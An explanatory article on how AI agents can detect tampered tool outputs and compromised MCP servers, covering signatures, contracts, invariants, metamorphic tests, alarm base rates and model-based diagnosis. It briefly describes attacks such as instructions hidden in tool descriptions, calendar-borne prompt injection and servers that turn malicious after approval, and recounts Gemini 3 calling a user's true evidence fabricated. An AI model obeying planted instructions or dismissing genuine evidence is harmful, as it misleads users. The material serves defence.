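# How agents can detect compromised tools and tampered inputs they cannot verify

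## The problem of relying on reports that cannot be checked

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps as it works through a task. It learns nearly everything second-hand, by querying a search engine, a database, a calculator or another agent and continuing with whatever text comes back. A component is anything the agent relies on for a report or an action, such as a tool, a data source, a document or another program. The agent usually cannot inspect its components, and often it cannot observe the facts they report either. It can still have expectations about how each component should behave, and a report that breaks those expectations is evidence that something has gone wrong.

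Suppose a haulage firm's agent has to decide in late April whether a load of seedlings bound for New York needs a heated trailer. It queries another company's weather tool, which reports 72°F and partly cloudy. That is warm for April but not unusual. The agent cannot read the tool's code, and it has no thermometer in New York. If it trusts the report and the temperature is actually 34°F and falling, the seedlings will die in an unheated trailer.

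In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced wrong answers of this kind. In one set-up, a tool ran the agent's calculation correctly, and the researchers then changed every number in the output, sometimes by as little as 1 per cent. They tested three kinds of tool, and with each kind, agents on average passed on the more plausible wrong answers more than a third of the time.

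### How an agent gets its information

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. The model can only write text, so ordinary software, which *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls the "scaffolding", connects it to the outside world. The scaffolding gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, here "New York" as the location. The scaffolding sends the call and adds the returned text to the model's input. From this longer input, the model writes its next step, which may be another call or the final answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the agent has finished or needs a person's help.

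The model receives the weather in New York only as a line of text, which sits in the same input as the user's own words and stays there. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes agent security in terms of a loop in which each returned result updates the agent's picture of the world, which then drives the next action. One wrong temperature can therefore end up in the trailer booking, the insurance form and the message to the customer.

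The haulage firm and the weather company need a common format for their exchange, and the usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, which replaces a separate cable for every device with one connector. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, describes a host (the application in which the model runs), clients inside the host, and servers that offer the tools. A client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it takes. The model chooses a tool largely based on that description, which the server's own author writes. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the sample tool is a weather service and its sample reply is the one above,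 72°F and partly cloudy, delivered as plain text. The standard is now widely used, and in July 2026 the project that maintains it counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Outside text also reaches a model through retrieval, in which a system fetches documents from a search engine or database and places them in the model's input. The model can then answer from the documents as well as from what it learned in training. Many systems find the documents with embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. This matching measures only similarity of meaning, so a false passage about April weather in New York matches about as well as a true one. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, links noisy and hostile retrieved text to confident wrong answers, and adds that an incomplete tool result can lead a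 model to fill the gap with something plausible.

### Why ordinary verification falls short

Computer security has good methods for checking a message's authenticity, meaning where it came from and whether it was altered, but these methods don't show whether the message is true. To make a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If someone changes even one digit of the message on the way, the check fails. A valid signature on a weather report that says it is 72°F in New York therefore shows that a holder of the weather company's key signed the report and that nobody altered it afterwards. The temperature could still be wrong, because a company with a broken sensor, or one that wants to deceive its customers, can put a valid signature on a false report.

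Guidance from the US National Security Agency treats the integrity of a message separately from trust in its content. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that the protocol has no built-in awareness of message integrity and recommends signing sensitive messages. It also recommends expiry times, because an attacker could otherwise resend an old report whose signature is still valid. It still warns operators never to trust outputs implicitly, even when they come from vetted components.

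Checking a result's format also can't establish that its contents are correct. An MCP server may publish an output schema, which lists the fields a result must contain and their types. One example in the specification requires a temperature in Celsius, given as a number. A reading of 22.5 passes the check, but so does any other number, including the 72 that would arrive if a programmer forgot to convert from Fahrenheit.

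Reading the tool's source code would reveal more, but often the agent cannot get it. A remote tool runs on its publisher's machines, as did 67% of the suspicious MCP servers that the security company Ox Security tracked in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even if the publisher posts code, the server may run something different. Remote attestation can partly address this problem through hardware. A processor measures the program inside a protected area and signs the measurement, so a client can refuse to use a server that runs anything unexpected. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this method but notes that it does not address vulnerabilities in the code it identifies.

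Even when the code is available, predicting what it will do can be hard. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Shi and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no checker can certify arbitrary agents as safe in advance, and it also applies to tools. The theorem rules out only a universal method, and an expert can often verify a particular small program. The more serious problem for the haulage firm is that even a flawless weather program will give false reports if its sensors send it false data.

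An agent can sometimes check a tool's answer with its own computation. If it asks for the factors of a large number, for example, it can multiply them together to check the result, which is far easier than finding them. But an agent that could easily recompute an answer would usually not have needed the tool, and some answers, such as the current temperature in a distant city, cannot be computed at all.

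Agents extend a good deal of trust by default. Anthropic allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and asks it to be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This seems sensible, but it is hard to say what counts as clear evidence when the agent sees only outputs.

### Where tampering can enter

A component is faulty when it behaves wrongly by accident, and compromised when someone has deliberately made it behave wrongly. An attacker who wants the agent to believe the evening will be warm can tamper with four things: the tool, its description, the channel and the content the tool passes on.

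The most direct way to falsify a report is to tamper with the tool itself. The publisher may be dishonest, an intruder may have taken over the server, or the program may include a malicious library. In each case the station reads 34 and the tool returns 72. A record of good behaviour offers limited protection because, as the NSA points out, an approved server's behaviour can change later, and users often receive no notice.

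An attacker can tamper with a tool's description without changing its code. The labels in a description can be false, and a post by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a server's operator marking a tool as read-only and having it delete files. A description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. The client places descriptions in the model's input as soon as it learns of them, so an instruction hidden in one can steer the model from then on. The security firm Trail of Bits named this attack "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025). The NSA recounts a demonstration in which the descriptions on a malicious server led an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which it obtained through a different, trusted server. Anyone who looked only at the step where the messages leaked would have suspected the wrong component. The malicious server had advertised a harmless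 instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use.

An attacker on the channel between server and agent can change a value from 34 to 72 while the software at both ends works properly. The Coalition for Secure AI traces such interception to missing encryption and badly checked certificates. Ordinary methods work against this attack, since the agent can expose the change by verifying a signature.

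Signatures and code inspections do much less against bad content that an uncompromised tool passes along. *Agent-Sentry* separates retrieval tools whose data the system's owner fully controls, such as an email program's list of drafts, from those whose data outsiders can influence. Inboxes, shared calendars and the open web are in the second group. The planted content may be a false statement, such as an invented temperature on a weather page, or an instruction meant to redirect the agent, which is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers have shown how an attacker can write instructions into the description of a calendar event, which the victim's calendar server then passes to the agent along with the time and place. The server's signature on that message would be genuine, and an inspection of the server's code would find nothing wrong.

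### Accident, attack or mistaken expectation

If the seedlings example took place in January, the same reply of 72°F would be suspicious, but the agent could not tell why from that number alone. The tool may be returning an old reading from last summer, or someone may have altered the report. The agent may also have the month wrong, in which case the tool is fine and the agent's expectation is wrong.

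Accidents are common enough that an agent that treated every anomaly as tampering would be of little use. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies failures that involve no attacker, in which an action succeeds but the agent receives an error, a timeout or an out-of-date reading. If the agent then tries again, it can book the same customer twice. The paper's remedy is to check the state of the world before any retry, to see whether the action has already taken effect. Accidents can also cause the same harm as an attack. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's risks, describes how a model that is mistaken about a tool's parameters can send sensitive data to a public log.

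An attack differs from a malfunction in that someone chooses the error. A broken sensor might report 400°F, but a person who wants the seedlings to die will report a believable temperature and make sure that other reports the agent is likely to check agree with it.

An agent's own mistakes are the easiest for it to overlook. In November 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The model refused to accept the date. Storyboard18 reported that when Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines, confirmed the date and apologised. Its suspicion had some basis, because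 all the evidence had come through one person who could in principle have forged it. But it apparently gave no weight to the simplest explanation, that its own knowledge was out of date, and it treated true reports as tampered ones.

### From an expectation to a decision

An agent can detect that something is wrong without localising the problem, that is, without finding out which component is wrong. Suppose the haulage agent consults a second weather service, which gives 19°F for the same place and hour. At least one of the two reports must be false, but the conflict does not show which. A reading from a thermometer at the firm's own New York depot probably would. An agent that has only detected a problem can stop or warn its user. Localising the problem also lets it drop the bad component and carry on with the others.

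Getting from one to the other takes a process, which in the January case would run roughly as follows.

1. **Expect.** The agent holds a behaviour model for each component, a statement of what it should output when it works properly, or of how its outputs should relate to other things the agent knows. January afternoons in New York seldom rise far above 50°F, and two weather services should agree to within a few degrees.
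2. **Notice.** The reply of 72°F contradicts both statements. An observation of this kind is a symptom.
3. **List suspects.** The tool may be wrong, or the channel, or the station whose readings the tool passes on, or the agent's own idea of the date. A diagnosis is a smallest set of misbehaving components that would account for every contradiction.
4. **Weigh them.** Trust is the agent's probability that a component will behave properly for a given purpose. A service with years of accurate readings starts higher than one that appeared last week, and each new symptom moves the figures.
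5. **Test.** The agent can send a probe, an extra query chosen because the rival diagnoses predict different answers to it. It might ask the suspect service for the temperature at a depot where the firm has a thermometer.
6. **Act.** The agent relies less on the component it has come to doubt. It may switch to another service or report the conflict to its user. It may also simply order the heated trailer, since needless heating costs far less than a dead load.

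In practice, probing a component to check its reports leads back to the same problem, because the answer is another report from a component that the agent cannot inspect. An attacker who foresees the probe can prepare an answer to it.

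## Models of how a component should behave

The haulage agent could doubt a report of 72°F in January only because it knew roughly what New York winters are like. Such expectations can come from a tool's documentation, its past replies, arithmetic or general knowledge. Some of these sources can expose much smaller errors than others.

### Written specifications

The most explicit behaviour model is a contract, a written statement of what a tool requires and what it guarantees. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for holding agents to formally stated rules, defines a contract as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the inputs and outputs together. For the weather tool, the precondition might be that the place exists and the requested hour is at most ten days ahead. The postcondition might be that the reply is for the same place and hour, and the temperature is a number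 between −60°F and 130°F.

The agent can check this postcondition without knowing the true temperature. The check will catch an out-of-date reply or a reading of 400°F from a broken sensor, but it misses every false value within the permitted range, such as 72°F when the true temperature is 34°F.

Someone also has to write the contract, which is laborious and error-prone for hundreds of changing tools. *SATORI* (Alonso, Martin-Lopez et al., 2025) uses a language model to derive postconditions from the documentation of web services. Yelp's documentation for business search, for instance, describes the price level as one of four values, from one dollar sign to four. For each field in a reply, the system asks the model a fixed list of questions, such as whether the field has a minimum or a set of permitted values, and turns the answers into executable checks. It scored 74.3% on F1 across 17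 operations from 12 industrial services. F1 combines the share of proposed checks that were correct with the share of correct checks that the system found. The checks also exposed 18 real bugs in seven services.

Records of past calls can supply what a tool's documentation leaves out. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) built 100 synthetic tools with known contracts and had language models infer each contract. From the documentation alone, several models inferred that a calendar search returns a list of events, but the next step in the task needed one event's identifier. The call records showed that identifier appearing after the search. With both the documentation and the records, Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 77% of the contracts exactly. Agents that used its inferred contracts to choose their next tool completed 98% of their tasks, compared with 99% for agents that used the correct contracts.

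These contracts state when a tool is useful and what kind of information it produces, but do not restrict the values it may return. The experiment also used only simulated tools that behaved properly. The 98% result therefore shows that inferred contracts can keep an agent from misusing its tools, but it is no evidence that they would expose a tampered reply.

A contract inferred from a tool's description also inherits the description's errors. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. The most common mismatch was a described function that the code lacked. Outdated documentation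 can cause these mismatches without any attacker, so a tool that breaks its specification may be carelessly documented rather than compromised.

### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that holds for every correct output. The most useful ones relate several values. For example, an invoice's lines must add up to its total, and a lorry must arrive after it departs. Suppose a carrier's tool returns charges of $400, $250 and $150 with a total of $808. None of the four figures looks odd by itself, but at least one must be wrong because the charges add up to $800. Any plausible range for freight charges would be too wide to catch this 1 per cent error. However, checking the sum misses errors that keep the invoice balanced, such as when an attacker raises every line and the total by 1 per cent.

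Software can also learn invariants from examples. Daikon observes other programs as they run and reports conditions that held every time. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) traces it to a 2007 paper. A later system, AGORA+, applies Daikon to the replies of web services. According to *MASTOR* (2026), AGORA+ learns both limits on single values and consistency rules between fields.

Alonso and colleagues compared AGORA+ with their own documentation-based method on the kinds of check that both support. AGORA+ scored slightly lower, at 69.3%, but each method found checks that the other missed, and together they recovered 90% of the correct ones. The weakness of AGORA+ is that it depends on the examples. If the firm had only asked about July, it might produce a check that New York's temperature never falls below 60°F. If the recorded replies were already false, it would learn them as normal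 behaviour.

### Relations between answers to related questions

Sometimes there is no practical way to check a program's answer on its own. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program on further inputs whose outputs must be consistent with the first. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines this required consistency, called a metamorphic relation, as a necessary property of what the program is meant to do.

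Chen and colleagues give an example that suits a haulage firm. Suppose a routing tool reports that the shortest route from Albany to New York runs through Poughkeepsie and is 150 miles long. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the agent would have to solve the whole problem again. It can instead ask the tool for the shortest route from New York to Albany, which should also be 150 miles, and for the two legs through Poughkeepsie, which should add up to 150. Chen and colleagues put a bug into a short route-finding program, and queries like these revealed it.

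A currency tool allows a similar test. At a rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar, $1,000 becomes €900, and converting the €900 back should give about $1,000, apart from rounding and any fee. If someone has changed only the dollar-to-euro rate, to 0.80, the agent gets €800 and then $889, well short of $1,000. But if the tool uses the false rate in both directions, the agent gets its $1,000 back and the test passes. Converting through yen might still expose the false rate, as long as the two yen rates are correct.

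The method needs no history or second source, but it requires extra calls. It works better for questions than for actions. Chen and colleagues advise against follow-up tests that would alter a live database, and by the same reasoning the agent should not book a second trailer to check whether the two bookings agree.

The relations can also be wrong. For example, one-way streets make some return trips longer, so a correct routing tool would fail the reverse-route test in many city centres. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes this as the method's perennial weakness, because people usually guess the relations or extract them from data. In *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026), language-model agents wrote relations and executable tests for two real web services. Many such tests stop before they check the relation,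 because the server crashes or its behaviour does not match its documentation.

### Past behaviour and learned simulators

A statistical profile summarises how a component has behaved so far, including its usual values, reply length and response time. It can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. If a weather tool's replies suddenly become five times longer, someone may have added instructions to them. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for abnormal agent runs using only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. An operator can collect these from network logs without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

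Profiles are bad at detecting slow change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a server that turns malicious in steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. A profile that keeps updating makes this attack easier, since each small change becomes part of what the agent treats as normal. Profiles also raise false alarms when legitimate behaviour is new. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an older finding by Sommer and Paxson that network security detectors trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real traffic.

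A learned simulator is more specific than a profile because it is trained on past calls to predict the output for a particular input. A profile might predict 40°F, give or take 8°F, for a January afternoon in New York. A simulator that also received this morning's readings from Philadelphia and Albany might come within 3°F. The simulator needs far more data than a profile, and it will be least accurate in unusual weather, when the firm most needs a correct report. An attacker could also have compromised the components that supply the Philadelphia and Albany readings.

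### A language model's own knowledge

An agent using a tool for the first time still has its language model's general knowledge. That is enough to make 72°F in January look odd, but not to determine whether the temperature is 34°F or 38°F. This knowledge also goes out of date. Gemini 3, for example, rejected the correct year, 2025.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds agents' own mistakes using "neural invariants", conditions that a language model has to judge because ordinary code cannot. For example, a tool call must fit the purpose stated in the step before it. One could write a similar condition to check the tool, such as that its reply must answer the question.

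The wording of the question greatly affects how well the model detects mismatches between a tool's description and its code. In one test, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used 400 real tools, about half of which did not match their descriptions. When asked whether description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches, though 96% of its flags were correct. When asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but only 79% of its flags were correct. When the researchers asked both questions and used a third query to settle disagreements, the model found 97% of the mismatches and 96% of its flags were correct.

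The 97% detection rate probably overstates how well the system would do in ordinary use, because the full system had already flagged half of the 400 tools. Among the 200 it had cleared, people found five mismatches. At that rate, the system would have missed nearly 380 of the roughly 15,000 tools it cleared in the whole survey, and its true detection rate would be nearer 83%.

### Residuals and thresholds

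To turn a numerical prediction into a symptom, the agent computes a residual:

residual = observed value − expected value

If the agent expects 40°F and the tool reports 72°F, the residual is 32°F. Whether that is large depends on how far good reports usually fall from the expectation. If the standard deviation is 8°F, the report is four standard deviations from the expected value, which would be very rare by chance. In late April, when the agent expects 63°F and the standard deviation is 9°F, the same report is only one standard deviation away and would not raise an alarm, even if the true temperature were 34°F.

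The agent also needs a threshold, the size of residual at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but produces more false alarms. The table shows this tradeoff for an attacker who adds 20°F to the true temperature, assuming the deviations follow a bell curve.

| Source of the expectation | Typical deviation | Alarm beyond | Good reports flagged | Tampered reports missed |
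|---|---|---|---|---|
| January average | 8°F | 16°F | 4.6% | 31% |
| January average | 8°F | 24°F | 0.3% | 69% |
| Second weather service | 2°F | 6°F | 0.3% | almost none |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The second weather service reduces both, because it gives a more precise expectation. Extreme deviations are also more common in practice than a bell curve predicts, so an agent should set its threshold from actual records where it can.

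A detector's threshold may perform differently on new data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks caught 68% in the test.

Some checks have no obvious residual. An invoice either adds up or it does not, and the only threshold is an allowance for rounding.

### Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

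When tampering is rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers tamper with 1 call in 10,000, and a check catches 95% of the tampered calls and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million calls, it will catch 95 of the 100 tampered ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of calls that attackers tamper with, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of good calls that it flags, then:

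share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the check caught every tampered call, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could flag no more than about 1 good call in 10,500. Overlooking this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson described in network intrusion detection.

Researchers have measured the same drop in detectors of planted instructions. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were real when 1 in 10 inputs was an attack, but only 7% were real when 1 in 1,000 was. Attacks were less rare in the study of hijacked agents, at 2% of runs, but one detector still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

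Nobody knows how often tool calls are tampered with, but some evidence suggests that crude attacks are rare. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry for openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions and found none. Statistically, that puts the rate below about 1 server in 3,700. However, the scan could not recognise disguised instructions and did not test whether the tools' replies were true.

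Alarms can justify precautions even though most of them are false. In the example above, an alarm raises the probability of tampering from 0.01% to 0.94%. Suppose the seedlings are worth $20,000 and trusting a false report would kill them all. The expected loss from trusting the report then rises from $2 to about $188. That justifies spending an extra $150 on a heated trailer, although the report is almost certainly true. It would not justify cutting the whole firm off from its weather service for a day, which would cost thousands.

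The first response to an alarm should therefore usually be easy and reversible, such as querying a different source. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, about 47% of the calls that failed both would be real cases of tampering. But the errors may not be independent. For example, an unseasonable heatwave would cause false alarms in both checks if both relied on the January average.

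*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that more false alarms can be acceptable in detecting fraudulent calls when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests running such checks only at high-value decisions. If attackers concentrate on those decisions, a larger share of the alarms there will be real.

### When there is no clean history

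Statistical profiles, learned simulators and invariants learned from past replies all depend on the component having once worked properly. A survey by Ox Security suggests that malicious tools are often malicious from the start. Ox examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including software packages, MCP servers and agent skills (packaged instructions for agents). For MCP servers, Infosecurity Magazine reported that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed.

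That figure only makes sense as a share of the servers that Ox judged malicious, since otherwise four-fifths of all MCP servers would be hostile. The survey's 67% for servers on publishers' own machines, mentioned earlier, probably doesn't represent MCP servers in general, since only 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census of the public registry listed a remote address. The first version that Ox observed may not have been the first one released, so some of the servers it judged malicious could have had an earlier clean period. Ox sells security products and has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but it is plausible that someone who builds a server for an attack would make it malicious from the start.

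Range checks, balancing totals, metamorphic relations and the language model's general knowledge still work against such a server, because they do not depend on the tool's past behaviour. A second source also helps if it is independent of the first.

The agent can also test a tool before relying on it. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends a new server made-up requests that contain no user data, and a language model judges whether the replies fit the tool's description. It then runs the server in a confined environment and records the server's file and network activity. After enough calls to form a baseline, it periodically compares recent behaviour against it. In tests with 76 malicious servers and six language models, the full system stopped 95% of the attacks on average, while undefended agents stopped 10%.

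The trial requests were much less effective against servers that behave well at first and turn malicious later. They caught between 2% and 55% of these, depending on the model, and the later stages caught most of the rest. Those stages need access to the machine running the server, which an agent does not have if the publisher hosts the server. The system also wrongly flagged between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model. The spacing of the reported percentages suggests that most of these tests used only about 17 harmless servers, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

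If an agent has no history with a server, the software that connects them can start one at first contact by recording the server's address and a digest of its package. The digest is a short code computed from the package's contents, and it changes if they do. Kraishan recommends this practice, known as trust on first use, along with a warning to the user whenever the address or digest changes. It doesn't protect against a server that was already malicious at first contact. It can also produce many false alarms, because harmless servers change often. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine.

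Freezing the software makes the record more useful. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had set to run one fixed release. It ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks because the launcher kept fetching newer versions. Corelight then froze five servers completely, and over the next two weeks their package lists matched the originals at all 457 starts. With a baseline that stable, even one mismatch would deserve attention. However, frozen software misses security fixes, so someone has to update it deliberately and record a new baseline each time.

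## From a contradiction to a list of suspects

When a report contradicts a behaviour model, any component the agent relied on for its prediction may be at fault. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to turn such contradictions into a list of suspects. They designed their method mostly for faulty electronics, but it needs only a description of how each component behaves when it works properly, so an agent can apply it to tools whose code it cannot read.

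### One wrong total out of two

Suppose the haulage firm's agent checks a customer's bill for two deliveries, one to a northern depot and one to a southern depot. Five components prepare the bill:

- Reader N reports the price of the north goods.
- Reader S reports the price of the south goods.
- Service F reports the freight charge, which is the same for both deliveries. The billing software fetches it once and passes it to both totallers.
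- Totaller TN adds the north goods and the freight charge.
- Totaller TS adds the south goods and the freight charge.

The customer contract sets each of the three amounts at $600, so both totals should be $1,200. The agent sees only the totals, which are $1,000 for the north and $1,200 for the south.

N may have reported $400, or TN may have added wrongly. F is less likely to be the cause, because a freight charge of $400 should have lowered both totals.

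The example copies the structure of a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) used that circuit to demonstrate the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that locates broken parts in electronic devices.

### What counts as a diagnosis

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987), published in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, formalizes this kind of reasoning. It starts from a system description, a list of components and a set of observations. The system description specifies how each component behaves when it works properly and how the components connect. In the freight example, the observations are the two totals.

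Reiter writes AB(c) for "component c is abnormal". Each behaviour model in the system description then has a condition attached:

- If not AB(N), north goods = 600.
- If not AB(S), south goods = 600.
- If not AB(F), freight = 600.
- If not AB(TN), north total = north goods + freight.
- If not AB(TS), south total = south goods + freight.

The description leaves open what an abnormal component does. If AB(N) is true, N could report any amount at all, including the correct one.

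To detect a problem, the agent assumes that no component is abnormal and checks whether this is consistent with the description and the observations. Here it is not, because it implies a north total of $1,200. To localise the problem, the agent has to give up some of its assumptions. Giving up all five would remove the contradiction, but a list of every component is no help. Reiter therefore appeals to parsimony and defines a diagnosis as a minimal set *D* of components for which all of the following are consistent:

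system description, observations, AB(c) for every c in *D*, and not AB(c) for every other component

"Minimal" means that no smaller set inside *D* would also work. Other explanations can still have fewer members than *D*, so the agent's list can include one diagnosis with a single component and another with two.

The agent could find the diagnoses by testing every set of components, but *n* components form 2ⁿ sets. Reiter instead starts from conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working properly, given the description and the observations. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

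The proof has two cases. If *D* has no member in some conflict set, the agent is still assuming that everything in that set works properly, so a contradiction remains. If *D* has a member in every conflict set, the components outside *D* include no complete conflict set, so they can all be working properly and no contradiction remains. The diagnoses are the smallest sets that remove every contradiction.

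### Deriving the suspects

The General Diagnostic Engine looks for conflicts by calculating the same quantity in several ways and recording which components each calculation relies on. The agent can do this with the freight charge:

| Freight charge | How the agent gets it | Components it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | The contract | F |
| $600 | South total minus south goods: 1,200 − 600 | S, TS |
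| $400 | North total minus north goods: 1,000 − 600 | N, TN |

The $400 figure contradicts both of the others. Each contradiction yields a conflict set of all the components behind the two figures. Comparing $400 with the contract gives {N, F, TN}, and comparing it with the south total gives {N, TN, S, TS}. The agent can ignore every other conflict set in the example because each contains one of these two.

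N and TN each belong to both conflict sets, so either is a diagnosis by itself. F belongs only to {N, F, TN}, so it must be paired with a member of the other set, {N, TN, S, TS}. Only S and TS are possible partners, because N and TN are each sufficient without F.

| Diagnosis | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| {N} | N reported $400 |
| {TN} | TN added $600 and $600 and returned $1,000 |
| {F, S} | F reported $400 and S reported $800 |
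| {F, TS} | F reported $400 and TS returned $1,200 instead of $1,000 |

F is very unlikely to be at fault because it also feeds a correct total. If F had reported $400, the south total could have been $1,200 only if another error had offset it by exactly $200. When components fail rarely and independently, two offsetting errors are much less likely than a single error in N or TN.

A correct total does not always clear the components behind it. De Kleer and Williams point out that a broken component may happen to give the right answer for the current inputs. For example, N may have reported $400 while F, also compromised, sent the correct charge this time. The two conflict sets rule out only five of the 32 possible sets of abnormal components: the empty set, {F}, {S}, {TS} and {S, TS}. The four diagnoses are the smallest of the 27 that remain.

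Some diagnostic programs do clear components whose outputs look right. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) discusses one that counts a component as faulty only if its current output is wrong. By that definition, the south total alone shows that F can be faulty only if S or TS is faulty too.

New evidence can also replace the whole list. Suppose the agent finds a record showing that the software passed on a freight charge of $500. The four diagnoses imply a charge of either $600 or $400, so the record rules them all out. F must now be wrong, along with either N or TN to explain the north total and either S or TS to explain the south total. This gives four new diagnoses of three components each. Reiter worked through the same case for the circuit and showed that crossing suspects off one by one is safe if only one component is at fault, but that otherwise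 new and larger diagnoses can appear.

### Searching for the smallest explanations

With two conflict sets, the agent can find the diagnoses by inspection. For larger problems, Reiter builds a hitting-set tree:

1. Write any conflict set at the root and draw a branch for each component in it.
2. At the end of each branch, look for a conflict set that contains none of the components on the path from the root.
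3. If there is one, write it there and branch again. If there is none, the components on the path form a hitting set.
4. Close any branch whose path includes a hitting set that the search has already found.

In the freight example, the root can be {N, F, TN}. The N and TN branches end there because both conflict sets contain those components, so {N} and {TN} are diagnoses. The F branch leads to the other conflict set, {N, TN, S, TS}, and splits into four. The search closes the N and TN branches under F because {N} and {TN} are already diagnoses, and the other two branches give {F, S} and {F, TS}. This takes six consistency checks, compared with up to 32 for testing every set. The search finishes each level of the tree before starting the next, so it finds the smallest diagnoses first and the agent can stop at any size.

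Reiter's published algorithm has a bug that can make it miss diagnoses, as Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. The search may start with a conflict set that is larger than necessary, later find a smaller one inside it, and then cut off the branches for the surplus components. If it has already closed another branch because one of these led to the same answer, it loses that answer. With the conflict sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, for example, it can find {b, c} but miss {a, b}.

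Their corrected version replaces the tree with a graph, in which several paths can lead to the same point. If the search cuts one path, the point stays in the graph as long as another path reaches it. The 2016 survey *The minimal hitting set generation problem* calls this version straightforward to implement and widely studied.

The correction probably matters for language-model agents. An agent that reasons in ordinary language could easily blame too many components, such as all five for the wrong north total. Reiter's original pruning could then drop the true explanation from the list.

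### Why the cost grows quickly

The number of possible sets grows from 32 with five components to more than a trillion with 40. Working from conflict sets usually avoids checking most of them. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, note that computing the minimal diagnoses is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every problem.

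Sometimes the list of diagnoses is too long. If an agent finds ten separate contradictions, each with three suspects of its own, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal diagnoses. Each consistency check can also take a lot of computation. Checking a few sums is easy, but Reiter points out that no procedure can decide consistency for every description written in first-order logic, the general language he uses.

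De Kleer and Williams found that the work of diagnosis usually grows only with the square or cube of the number of components, because one, two or three broken components can normally explain the symptoms. With 40 components, there are 10,700 sets of one to three. Considering only these small sets is riskier against an attacker, who may compromise four or more components at once by taking over the server that runs them. They also suggest grouping components into modules and looking inside a module only if it is suspect. An agent could group its tools by server, so that a takeover of one server counts as a single failure.

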